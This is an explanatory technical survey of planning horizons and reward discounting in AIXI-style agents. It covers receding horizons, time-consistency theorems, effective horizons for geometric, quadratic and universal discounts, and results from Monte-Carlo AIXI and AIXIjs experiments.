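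To choose an action, the agent needs a rule for such ranges. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which here gives the lowest expected value compatible with the incomplete probabilities. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future after the predictions stop is an endless series of zeros. This has the same value as death, so both interpretations lead to the same choices.

The two interpretations can differ if the lowest possible reward is not 0. In the perilous environment, every reward is 1 or 2. If the interaction really ends, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3. If only the agent's predictions end, the agent will still receive at least 1 in every later cycle, and the same policy is worth 4/3. The safe policy is worth 1 in both cases, so which action is better depends on the interpretation.

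The worst-case rule also removes the dependence on the zero point. Subtracting 1 from all rewards lowers the value of every future, including the worst, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An agent with negative rewards therefore has no incentive to seek out situations that its programs cannot predict. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. One alternative, due to Solomonoff, rescales the available predictions so that they add up to 1, which would give green a probability of 0.625.

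Interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not make the horizon problem easier. If the agent survives after its predictions stop, it keeps collecting rewards, and Wyeth and Hutter still need weights with a finite sum to add up those rewards.

### Environments with a bounded total reward

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure of machine intelligence that must score agents over unlimited time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that earns 0.9 per cycle with one that averages 0.2 for 80 cycles while it explores, then earns 1 per cycle. The first agent has the higher total reward until cycle 640, and the second does after that, so their ranking depends on how early and late rewards are weighted. A geometric discount sets this weighting with a parameter, and Legg and Hutter did not want such a parameter in a universal definition.

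Their solution is to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then a plain sum:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\right] \leq 1$$

This formula has no endpoint or discount. According to Legg and Hutter, the rewards the environment gives already reflect any preference for receiving them earlier or later.

The condition excludes most of the environments that make the horizon problem difficult, at least in their original form. It rules out any environment that can give a reward of 1/2 in every cycle forever, including the investment environment, the work-and-holiday environment and the one with doubling blocks. These environments meet the condition only if their rewards are scaled down, and the choice of scaling can determine the best action. Suppose the investment environment has a delay of 10. If the reward of cycle $t$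 is multiplied by $0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}$, the safe course is worth 0.5 and the investment 0.90. If the multiplier is $1/(t(t+1))$ instead, the safe course is still worth 0.5, but the investment is worth only 1/11. Both versions satisfy the bound and have short programs.

Legg and Hutter discuss the objection that the real universe does not limit anyone's reward. They reply that reward is an interpretation of what happens in the world, and that strictly speaking it should come from a separate goal system, which could enforce the limit. They suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to do so. The designer therefore still has to choose how far ahead the agent plans, but makes that choice when designing the rewards instead of the agent. In the mixture, how far ahead the agent plans also depends on the reference machine, which determines how much weight each schedule of rewards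 gets.

Lattimore and Hutter call the approach elegant because an environment can express more complicated preferences about time than a list of weights can. They also note that a discount lets the person in charge directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

A bounded total doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. In the wait-or-stop environment, the total is always below 1, yet stopping one cycle later is always better. Legg and Hutter's measure can still score any given agent there, but AIXI's definition requires a policy with the highest value. Lattimore and Hutter add the condition that the expected reward still to come must approach zero under every policy. The wait-or-stop environment meets this condition if it is applied to each policy separately, since an agent that stops in cycle $k$ earns nothing afterwards and one that never stops earns nothing at all. A best policy must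 exist if the remaining reward approaches zero at a common rate for all policies. For any tolerance, there is then a cycle after which no policy can earn more than that amount, so the environment determines the horizon.

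## Planning a fixed number of steps ahead from each moment

A designer who knows neither the agent's lifetime nor the odds of its ending can let the endpoint move forward with the agent. In cycle $k$ the agent then counts rewards up to cycle

$$m_k = k + h - 1$$

where $h$ never changes. With $h = 10$, it counts the rewards of cycles 1 to 10 in cycle 1 and those of cycles 2 to 11 in cycle 2. Each time it plans for the whole window, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. This arrangement is a receding horizon.

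The agent never reaches a final cycle, so it never changes its behaviour because time is running out, and the designer does not need to know how long the agent will run. Every search covers the same number of cycles, which limits the computation. The universal mixture $\xi$ predicts well only over horizons much shorter than the agent's age, and any constant horizon $h$ eventually becomes short enough.

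Chess programs have long worked in a similar way. A program that cannot search to the end of the game examines possible continuations to a certain depth, scores the resulting positions by a rule of thumb such as the balance of pieces, makes its move, and searches again after the opponent replies. Control engineers use the same scheme, called model predictive control, for machines and chemical plants. A computer finds the best settings for a limited period ahead, applies the first of them, measures the result, and repeats the calculation. Much of the benefit comes from the repeated measurements, which correct errors in the computer's model of the plant.

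### The horizons of Monte-Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built the first practical approximation of AIXI. They note that AIXI, as a mathematical ideal, can plan over all the cycles left in its maximal lifespan. A real program cannot search that far, so they used the largest fixed horizon their computing resources allowed.

A full expectimax calculation takes a lot of computation even with a short horizon. One of their tasks has four actions, one observation and two possible rewards, which makes eight possibilities per cycle and about 69 billion over 12 cycles. Their program instead runs simulations that each follow one possible course of events for $h$ cycles. In each simulation, the program favors actions that did well in earlier ones, chooses at random once it reaches situations it has no statistics for, and then updates the average reward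 of every action along the way. The computation per simulation grows only in proportion to $h$. For prediction, the program replaces $\xi$ with a mixture of simpler models that use a limited number of recent bits.

For each of eight test tasks, the table gives the horizon, and the experience and average reward at which the agent played optimally or nearly so. The reward scales differ between tasks.

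| Task | Horizon $h$ | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 10 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

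Short horizons were enough because the tasks are short. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the agent makes one decision per round. In tic-tac-toe it makes at most five moves per game, and in the grid the goal is never more than six moves away. These tasks are close to a series of independent episodes, where a horizon is long enough if it covers one episode. None of them lets the agent give up reward now for a larger reward that comes only after 20 cycles.

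The quality of the search also affected the score. In the extended tiger task, the agent has to listen at two doors while seated, stand up, and then open the door that does not hide a tiger. A simpler planner with the same horizon of 4 compared only the first actions and filled in the rest at random. It averaged −0.97, while the fuller search averaged 3.97.

A ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. With $h = 4$ it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. The short horizon may have contributed to the erratic behavior, because food five or more steps away adds no reward to any plan the agent considers.

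Veness and colleagues chose the horizon separately for each task to balance the agent's ability against computing time. Their optimality theorem does not cover this choice, because it assumes an agent that considers its whole remaining lifetime, in environments where no mistake is permanent. Another of their theorems does apply to a capped horizon $h$. It bounds the total squared error in the agent's estimates of value, but the bound grows with the cube of $h$, so doubling $h$ makes it eight times as large.

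Later approximations have mostly changed how the agent predicts. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) let the agent base its predictions on logical statements about its history and tested it on controlling epidemics in contact networks. They kept the finite lookahead and the same search method.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, dropped the search. Their agent learns to predict, for each action, the total reward of the next $H$ cycles, and then usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The horizon still limits learning, because the true total is available only after those $H$ cycles. The agent therefore needs at least $H$ predictors that take turns, and with $H = 12$ each of them learns from at most one cycle in twelve. Their experiments reused the 2011 horizons of 4 for rock-paper-scissors, 2 for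 Kuhn poker and 12 for the grid. Their agent did better than Monte-Carlo AIXI with the same limited computing time, though Monte-Carlo AIXI can still play optimally with far more time.

### An agent that never stops waiting

The main weakness of a receding horizon is that the agent can keep making a good plan without ever carrying it out. The clearest case is the wait-or-stop environment, where the agent is rewarded only when it first stops. An agent with a fixed lifetime stops in its last cycle.

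With a receding horizon of $h = 2$, the agent in cycle $k$ compares two plans. Stopping now gives a reward of $(k-1)/k$, and waiting one cycle before stopping gives $k/(k+1)$, which is always slightly more, so the agent waits. It faces the same comparison in the next cycle, with $k$ one higher, and waits again. It therefore never stops, and its total reward is 0. Lattimore and Hutter work through this case and call it an example of the worst possible behaviour that a change of plans can cause.

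A longer window does not help. With $h = 10$ the agent always plans to stop in the last cycle of the window:

| Cycle | Reward for stopping now | Planned stop | Planned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | cycle 10 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.500 | cycle 11 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.900 | cycle 19 | 0.947 |
| 100 | 0.990 | cycle 109 | 0.991 |

In cycle 100, the agent gives up a guaranteed reward of 0.990 for a planned improvement of less than 0.001. An agent with $h = 1$ would do better. It expects no gain from waiting, so it stops in cycle 2 for a reward of 0.5, unless the tie-breaking rule makes it stop in cycle 1 with no reward.

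The agent is wrong about how it will act later. In cycle 1, the expectimax calculation chooses the action for cycle 10 as if no later rewards counted. When cycle 10 arrives, the agent counts rewards up to cycle 19 and chooses differently. Experience cannot correct this error, because the calculation always selects later actions by maximizing expected reward up to the current plan's last cycle, and no observation changes that rule.

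### Which agents keep to their plans

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent avoids this problem in every environment if and only if its weights in each cycle $k$ are its original weights multiplied by a constant, $d^k_t = \alpha_k d^1_t$.

Rescaling never changes which policy is best. To see why nothing weaker is enough, suppose the agent must choose between a reward $r_1$ in cycle $t_1$ and a reward $r_2$ in a later cycle $t_2$. Choose their sizes so that in cycle 1 it finds them equally good:

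$$r_1\, d^1_{t_1} = r_2\, d^1_{t_2}$$

If the ratio of the two weights is different in cycle $k$, the agent then strictly prefers one of the rewards. A small enough change in the reward sizes would make it prefer the other in cycle 1 without changing its preference in cycle $k$, so in the modified environment it changes its plan. A consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between every pair of weights constant, so all the weights must change by the same factor.

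A constant horizon fails this test because no factor can turn a weight of 0 into 1.

A horizon proportional to the agent's age, $h_k = \beta k$, fails for the same reason, because its endpoint $m_k = (1+\beta)k - 1$ also moves. A growing horizon does eventually cover any delay, whereas an agent with a constant $h$ always rejects investments whose delay is more than half of $h$. But in the wait-or-stop environment, an agent with $\beta = 1$ plans in cycle 10 to stop in cycle 19, and in cycle 19 it plans to stop in cycle 37. The planned date keeps getting further away, so the agent again receives nothing. (With $\beta = 1/2$, the agent can stop in cycle 2 for 0.5, because its horizon there is a single cycle.) If all rewards inside the window have equal weight, the only consistent choice is a fixed endpoint, which is the fixed lifetime.

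A change of plan can also be an improvement. Suppose an agent with $h = 5$ will have to choose in cycle 3 between a reward of 0.5 in cycle 5 and a reward of 1 in cycle 6. In cycle 1 its window ends at cycle 5, so it plans to take the 0.5. From cycle 2 onwards its window includes cycle 6, so it plans to take the larger reward instead.

Lattimore and Hutter also bound the loss that inconsistency can cause. Measured by the weights of cycle 1, the agent's loss is at most a sum of the amounts by which its weights change over time. For a receding horizon with equal weights, this sum is $2h$. The agent cannot lose more than $h$ anyway, so the bound is uninformative. The bound is much more useful if the weights shrink with time and the window only cuts off their tail. With weights of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and a window of 50 cycles, the rewards that enter the window later have a combined weight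 of less than 0.05. The loss is then at most about 0.09 out of a possible total of about 9. A deep enough search can therefore approximate a consistent agent with shrinking weights, but not one that weights all rewards equally over an endless future.

### Postponement that does good

Against tit-for-tat, the same postponement helps the agent. With two or more cycles left, the best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the last cycle. An agent with $h \geq 2$ always has at least two cycles in its window, so it never reaches the planned defection and cooperates forever. Over ten cycles it scores two points less than an agent with a fixed lifetime of 10, but it gains far more than that if the game continues and the opponent is as unforgiving as Grim.

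The receding horizon also prevents failure in the work-and-holiday environment, where $s$ cycles of work earn $s^2$ cycles of holiday and an agent with an infinite lifetime works forever. With $h = 100$, the agent works for 10 cycles. By then it has earned 100 cycles of holiday, enough to fill the window, so more work could not raise the total reward it counts. It goes on holiday, later starts work again, and earns an average of about 0.9 per cycle for as long as it runs. In the wait-or-stop environment, the agent never reaches such a point, because waiting one more cycle always increases the reward within the window.

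Lattimore and Hutter note that game programs with a fixed search depth are common and that serious inconsistency in them seems rare. They presume that most strategic games do not reward postponement in the way their example does.

An earlier experiment found a milder disadvantage of planning a fixed number of steps ahead. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) tested a simplified version of AIXI with two kinds of horizon. One version always searched 8 steps deep. The other searched 8 steps deep, then 7, and so on down to 2 before returning to 8, so its endpoint stayed in place for several cycles at a time. The second version always did better.

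The difference was clearest in a game called Stag Hunt, in which both players get 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The opponent began by defecting and cooperated only after the agent had cooperated twice in a row. With a maximum depth of 9, the version with a fixed endpoint learned to cooperate, but the receding version did not. Poland and Hutter explain that the receding version might start exploring in one cycle and stop in the next, because the search then reached a different depth. If it stopped after cooperating once, it would not see the opponent cooperate in return.

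The countdown ended at 2 because a one-step search would have made the agent defect in the prisoner's dilemma and interrupt its runs of cooperation. In the wait-or-stop environment, however, counting down to 1 would be the right choice. An agent that counts down from 8 to 2 waits in cycle 7, starts again at 8 in cycle 8, and never stops. If it counted down to 1, it would stop in cycle 8 and receive 7/8.

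### Estimating what comes after the window

One remedy is to add an estimate $\hat V$ of the reward still obtainable after the window. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_k + \dots + r_{k+h-1} + \hat V(z_{<k+h})\right]$$

The plain receding horizon sets $\hat V$ to zero, so the agent ignores rewards after the horizon. In Monte-Carlo AIXI, for example, the random continuations estimate rewards only up to the horizon. If $\hat V$ were instead the exact best value from the end of the window to a fixed final cycle, the agent would act as if it had searched all the way to that cycle, even with $h = 1$.

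For the investment with a delay of 10 cycles, adding an estimate of later reward changes the agent's choice. With $h = 10$ and no estimate, the safe course is worth 5 and the investment 0, so the agent chooses the safe course. If $\hat V$ covers another 90 cycles, the safe course is worth 5 + 45 = 50 and the investment 0 + 90 = 90, so the agent invests. The estimate allows a shorter search, but someone still has to decide how many cycles it should cover, and therefore how much of the future should count.

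A good estimate is easiest to define in games, because they end. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a neural network to estimate the value of positions at the edge of its search. The network had a definite quantity to learn, namely who would win. The rule of thumb in an ordinary chess program estimates the same thing less accurately. When a task has no end, as with the robots that Pardo and colleagues trained to keep hopping, the designer needs a discount to make the value finite.

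If $h$ is at least 2, no estimate makes the agent stop in the wait-or-stop environment. Stopping now and stopping in the next cycle both fall inside the window, and nothing is left to earn after either. Stopping in the next cycle earns more, so the agent always prefers it to stopping now, whatever value it gives to not having stopped by the end of the window. Without discounting, this environment has no best plan over an endless future, so no estimate could lead the agent to one. A geometrically discounted agent does stop, because the gain from waiting eventually becomes smaller than the loss from discounting.

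### A game between the agent's successive selves

An agent could also take its future changes of mind into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one for each cycle. Each player chooses a single action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by the weights of its own cycle. Lattimore and Hutter look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which here means a policy that no player would want to depart from, given what the others do.

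In one example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at once or continue. If it continues, it receives 1 and then chooses between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 in the next cycle. In cycle 1, the agent weights the rewards of the three cycles by 2, 1 and 2. In cycle 2, it weights the rewards of the two remaining cycles by 3 and 1.

| Rewards | Value in cycle 1 | Value in cycle 2 of what remains |
|---|---|---|
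| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that trusts its plan continues in cycle 1, expecting a value of 9. In cycle 2 it prefers the immediate 3, so it gets a value of only 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 and gets a value of 8.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium exists for every list of weights and every environment they consider. In the wait-or-stop environment, it prevents endless waiting. With $h = 2$, a player does better to wait if the next player will stop, and to stop now if the next player will wait, since any reward would then lie outside its window. The players must therefore alternate, with either the even-cycle or the odd-cycle players stopping. The agent receives 1/2 in cycle 2 if the even-cycle players stop, or 2/3 in cycle 3 if the odd-cycle players stop and it gets past cycle 1, where stopping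 gives no reward. With $h = 10$, the same reasoning gives ten possible patterns, with rewards between 1/2 and 10/11. The agent can also still cooperate with tit-for-tat. If all later players cooperate, a player with $h = 2$ gets 3 + 3 for cooperating and only 5 + 0 for defecting.

The theory does not determine which equilibrium the players should follow, even though the choice affects the reward. The agent must also know exactly how it will weight rewards in every later cycle. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which no list of weights in an ordinary expectimax calculation reproduces the equilibrium behaviour. They see the existence of several equilibria as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

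Some recent agents predict their own later actions instead of deriving them from known weights. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Self-AIXI, which keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies. It uses the policy mixture to forecast its own actions and maximises only over the present action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan this way too, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

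Such an agent could escape the wait-or-stop environment even with a receding horizon. If a long record of waiting led it to predict that it would keep waiting, it would assign waiting a value of zero and stop. But the prediction would then be wrong because the agent acted on it, which cannot happen with a prediction about the weather. Kim and Lee's agent also learns from the results of its own behaviour, and they can prove that it becomes nearly optimal only by assuming that the correct forecast is among those it considers from the start.

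## Discounting future rewards and the effective horizon

Discounting removes the endpoint altogether. The agent counts every future reward, but the reward of cycle $i$ has a weight $\gamma_i$, and the weights have a finite sum. Hutter writes $\Gamma_k$ for the weight that remains from cycle $k$ on and defines the discounted value as

$$V_{k\gamma} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i\, r_i, \qquad \Gamma_k = \sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma_i$$

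In an uncertain environment the agent maximises the expectation of this quantity. Dividing by $\Gamma_k$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 and gives a steady reward of 0.7 per cycle a value of 0.7 in every cycle. The weight of a reward depends on the number of the cycle in which it arrives, not on how far away that cycle is. As time passes, the remaining weights therefore change only by the common factor $1/\Gamma_k$, and the agent keeps to its plans.

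If the weights depended on the delay instead, the agent would usually be inconsistent. Suppose a reward $j$ cycles ahead always had weight $g(j)$. For consistency, the weights in cycle 2 would have to be a constant multiple of those in cycle 1, so $g(j) = \alpha\, g(j+1)$ for every $j$. Only weights that shrink by the same factor in every cycle satisfy this. People seem to violate this condition. Hutter cites evidence from psychology and economics that a one-day delay matters more to them if it starts now than if it starts in a year.

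The value also obeys a recursion:

$$V_{k\gamma} = \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_k}\,r_k + \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_k}\,V_{k+1,\gamma}$$

The agent can approximate the value by stopping after $H$ cycles and using any number between 0 and 1 for the remaining value, since there is no last cycle to work backwards from. The error is at most $\Gamma_{k+H}/\Gamma_k$, the share of the discount weight from cycle $k$ onward that falls after those $H$ cycles.

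### The effective horizon

Hutter measures how far such an agent looks ahead by its effective horizon, the smallest number of cycles after which at most half of the remaining weight is left:

$$h_k^{\text{eff}} = \min\{h \geq 0 : \Gamma_{k+h} \leq \tfrac12\,\Gamma_k\}$$

In the investment environment, the safe course is worth 1/2, and the investment is worth $\Gamma_{k+d}/\Gamma_k$, the share of the weight that lies beyond its delay of $d$ cycles. The agent therefore invests exactly when $d$ is smaller than the effective horizon.

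Rewards beyond that point can still affect the agent's choice. If the safe course gave a reward of only 0.1 per cycle, the agent would invest as long as more than a tenth of the weight lay beyond the delay. Kim and Lee use a more general definition, in which the $\eta$-effective horizon is the number of cycles until at most a share $\eta$ of the weight remains. If the weights are multiplied by 0.99 each cycle, this horizon is 69 cycles for $\eta = 0.5$, 230 for $\eta = 0.1$ and 459 for $\eta = 0.01$.

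The next table gives the weights Hutter compared in 2006 and the effective horizon each produces at three cycles. The symbol ~ marks formulas that hold approximately for large $k$.

| Discount | Weight $\gamma_k$ | Remaining weight $\Gamma_k$ | Effective horizon | Cycle 10 | Cycle 100 | Cycle 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, $m=1000$ | 1 up to $m$, then 0 | $m-k+1$ | $\frac12(m-k+1)$ | 496 | 451 | 1 |
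| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma^k$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma^k$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
| Power, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $k^{-1-\varepsilon}$ | ~ $k^{-\varepsilon}/\varepsilon$ | ~ $(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1)\,k$ | about 30 | about 300 | about 3000 |
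| Near-harmonic | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | ~ $1/\ln k$ | ~ $k^2$ | about 80 | about 9,800 | about 1 million |

(Hutter's introduction gives the geometric horizon as roughly $\ln(1/\gamma)$, which would be 0.05 cycles for $\gamma = 0.95$. His table has the correct formula.)

The quadratic weights from cycle $k$ on sum to $1/k$, because $1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i - 1/(i+1)$ and all terms except the first cancel. Half of that weight remains when the cycle number has doubled, so an agent in cycle 100 has an effective horizon of 100 cycles, equal to its age. The near-harmonic weights start in cycle 2, because $\ln 1 = 0$. They decline only slightly faster than $1/k$, whose sum is infinite.

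### Geometric discounting and its time scale

Geometric discounting is the standard choice in reinforcement learning. Unless a known, constant risk that the interaction will end determines $\gamma$, the designer has to choose it, which makes the time scale $1/(1-\gamma)$ as arbitrary as a fixed lifetime. Hutter points out that any effective horizon is too short for some task. His example is that five cycles are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess.

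Changing $\gamma$ can also reverse a permanent decision for no apparent reason. In the environment with doubling blocks, where two courses alternate in yielding a reward of 1 per cycle, the first course is worth 0.506 and the second 0.494 if $\gamma = 0.95$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the values are 0.499 and 0.501, so the agent chooses the second. The order keeps reversing as $\gamma$ approaches 1, as it does when the lifetime $m$ grows.

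Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 therefore does not remove the need to choose a horizon, and Hutter had already warned in 2003 that it is prone to the same problems as an infinite lifetime. The work-and-holiday environment is another example. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ does best by repeatedly working for 11 cycles and then taking 121 off. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the best stretch of work is 35 cycles. This stretch grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and in the limit the agent never goes on holiday.

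If a designer starts with a small $\gamma$ and raises it as the agent gains experience, the agent may abandon its earlier plans. For example, if it plans with $\gamma = 0.95$ in cycle 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$ in cycle 100, the ratios between the weights it gives future rewards change. The agent stays consistent only if the designer fixes the whole schedule of weights from the beginning.

### Power discounting and the agent's age

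Under power discounting, the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, and its plans remain consistent. Hutter finds this natural, because people aged $k$ years usually don't plan for more than perhaps the next $k$ years. In 2006 he recommended the quadratic version.

Another advantage of quadratic discounting is that the unit of time hardly matters. If a designer speeds up an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ from one cycle per second to a thousand, its effective horizon drops from 69 seconds to 0.069 seconds, unless the designer also adjusts $\gamma$. An agent that discounts quadratically and has been running for an hour looks an hour ahead at either speed.

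The quadratic agent's choice depends on when its clock started. In cycle 1, half of its weight is on the immediate reward. If it is then offered the investment with a 10-cycle delay, the investment is worth 1/11 and the safe course 1/2, so it takes the safe course and receives 1/2 per cycle forever. If the same offer came in cycle 11, the investment would be worth 11/21, and the agent would accept it. The environment can be the same in both cases, and the agent may know its rules perfectly in both.

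The designer could start counting at 1000 instead of 1, which gives the agent an effective horizon of 1000 cycles from the outset. But then the designer would have to justify the number 1000, as with the lifetime. The designer must also decide where the count starts when an engineer installs a new version of the agent that keeps all its memories. If it restarts at 1, an agent with years of experience will plan no further ahead than a new one.

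The exponent must also be chosen. With $\varepsilon = 2$ the effective horizon is about 0.4 times the agent's age, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is about 1000 times the agent's age. Hutter notes that a large multiple would again need justification, so he wants a multiple of order 1. Such a multiple limits how far the agent can look ahead. In 2003 he thought this limit might be acceptable for all practical purposes, but he was uncomfortable building it into the theory from the start.

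### The universal discount

His preference at the time was the universal discount,

$$\gamma_k = 2^{-K(k)}$$

where $K(k)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number $k$. AIXI's mixture weights unknown delays in the same way. So much of the weight lies on enormous numbers with short descriptions that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. Hutter describes it as the largest horizon for which the reward sum is guaranteed to be finite and a program can still approximate it from below.

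He also argues that this discount can reproduce the others. Suppose the environment supplies rewards that are already scaled down, with a maximum of $2^{-K(k)}$ in cycle $k$. Any computable discount with a finite sum fits under this maximum when multiplied by a small enough constant. An environment can therefore make the agent behave as if it discounted geometrically, by keeping its rewards below a constant times $\gamma^k$. The reverse is impossible, because under a maximum that shrinks geometrically, distant rewards are too small to matter. On this view, whoever designs the rewards chooses the time scale instead of the agent, much as with Legg and Hutter's bound on the total reward.

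The universal discount has two drawbacks that the power discounts lack. No program can compute $K(k)$ exactly, so no one can write down the exact weights. The weights are also irregular. A million is easy to describe, while a typical six-digit number such as 739,184 probably is not. If the shortest program for 1,000,000 is 10 bits shorter, a reward in that cycle counts 1024 times as much. The agent would then prefer a reward of 0.001 in cycle 1,000,000 to a reward of 1 in cycle 739,184, although the smaller reward comes about 260,000 cycles later. Which numbers are easy to describe depends partly on the reference machine, so the agent's preferences about time also depend on it.

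The near-harmonic weights avoid both drawbacks and still let the agent plan far ahead. But their effective horizon is about $k^2$ cycles, so the agent soon has to rely on predictions about a future many times longer than its past.

### Waiting for a single payment

In the wait-or-stop environment, where the agent receives $(k-1)/k$ if it first stops in cycle $k$, discounting keeps it from waiting forever. A geometric agent should stop in cycle $k$ once the reward for stopping is at least as large as the discounted reward for stopping one cycle later:

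$$\frac{k-1}{k} \geq \gamma\,\frac{k}{k+1}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k \geq \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}$$

A power-discounting agent stops in cycle 2 for any exponent. With quadratic weights, stopping in cycle 2 contributes $\frac12 \times \frac16 = 0.083$ to the weighted sum, while stopping in cycle 3 contributes $\frac23 \times \frac1{12} = 0.056$. Stopping later contributes still less.

| Discount | Stops in cycle | Reward |
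|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | 5 | 0.80 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.99$ | 10 (tie with 11) | 0.90 |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.999$ | 32 | 0.97 |
| Quadratic or any other power | 2 | 0.50 |
| Near-harmonic | 2 | 0.50 |

The agents whose effective horizons grow without limit get the smallest reward. An effective horizon measures how an agent values an endless stream of rewards, but the value of a single reward depends only on the weights of the cycles in which it could arrive. Power weights fall steeply at first. From cycle 2 to cycle 3, the quadratic weight drops by half, while the reward for stopping rises by only a third.

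The agent becomes more patient with age, but slowly. If it first enters the wait-or-stop environment after 1000 cycles elsewhere, and the rewards start again from the beginning, then with quadratic weights it stops in the 23rd cycle after entering, for a reward of 0.96. The waiting time grows only in proportion to the square root of the agent's age, whereas the effective horizon grows in proportion to the age.

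A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ would wait 32 cycles there, even though its effective horizon is shorter, at 693 cycles compared with about 1000 for the quadratic agent. At that age, the quadratic agent's weights fall by about 0.2 per cent per cycle and the geometric agent's by 0.1 per cent. The quadratic agent has the longer effective horizon because its discount rate keeps declining afterwards.

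### Average reward and discounted value

In 2006, Hutter connected discounting with average reward by comparing two limits. One is the average of the first $m$ rewards as $m$ grows. The other is the discounted value $V_{k\gamma}$, which measures how good the future looks from cycle $k$, as $k$ grows. His main theorem is that the two limits are equal whenever both exist, for every sequence of bounded rewards and every discount whose weights never increase.

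One limit can exist without the other, depending on how a second measure of foresight, the quasi-horizon $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, grows with $k$. The quasi-horizon is the number of cycles the remaining weight would last if every cycle used as much as the present one. It is 20 for $\gamma = 0.95$, $k+1$ for quadratic weights and about $k \ln k$ for near-harmonic ones. If it grows at least in proportion to $k$, the discounted limit exists whenever the average one does. If it grows at most in proportion to $k$, the converse holds. Power discounts satisfy both conditions, so with them either both limits exist or neither does.

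Three sequences of 1s and 0s show the differences:

| Rewards | Average | Geometric | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates between two values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … cycles | 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … cycles | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

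In the second row, the runs eventually become much longer than any fixed horizon. A geometric agent at the start of a long run gives almost all its weight to that run, so its value is close to 1 if the run is 1s and close to 0 if it is 0s. The quadratic agent's horizon grows faster than the runs, so the agent averages over more and more of them. In the third row, the runs grow as fast as the quadratic agent's horizon, and only the near-harmonic agent looks far enough ahead to average them out.

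The theorem requires that the weights never increase, because otherwise a discount could pick out particular cycles. For example, if all the weight is on the even cycles and all the rewards are in the odd ones, the discounted value is 0 and the average reward is 1/2. The weights of the universal discount go up and down, so the theorem does not cover it.

Hutter recommends quadratic weights partly because of this result and partly because they have no artificial time scale. The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same sequence of rewards, so it does not imply that an agent that maximises discounted value also obtains the highest average. When the quadratic agent turns down the investment in cycle 1, both limits are 1/2, as the theorem requires, but the agent could have made both 1 by investing.

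### Experiments with AIXIjs

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presented a program that runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) extended the program to arbitrary discount functions. The experiments used AIμ, which knows its environment, so that learning would not affect the results.

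In the test environment, the agent chooses between a small reward now and a large one later. In each cycle it can take a reward of 4, which sends it back to the start, or move one step along a chain for no reward. The sixth step in a row gives a reward of 1000. Over 200 cycles, an agent that always moves along the chain earns 33,000 and one that always takes the small reward earns 792.

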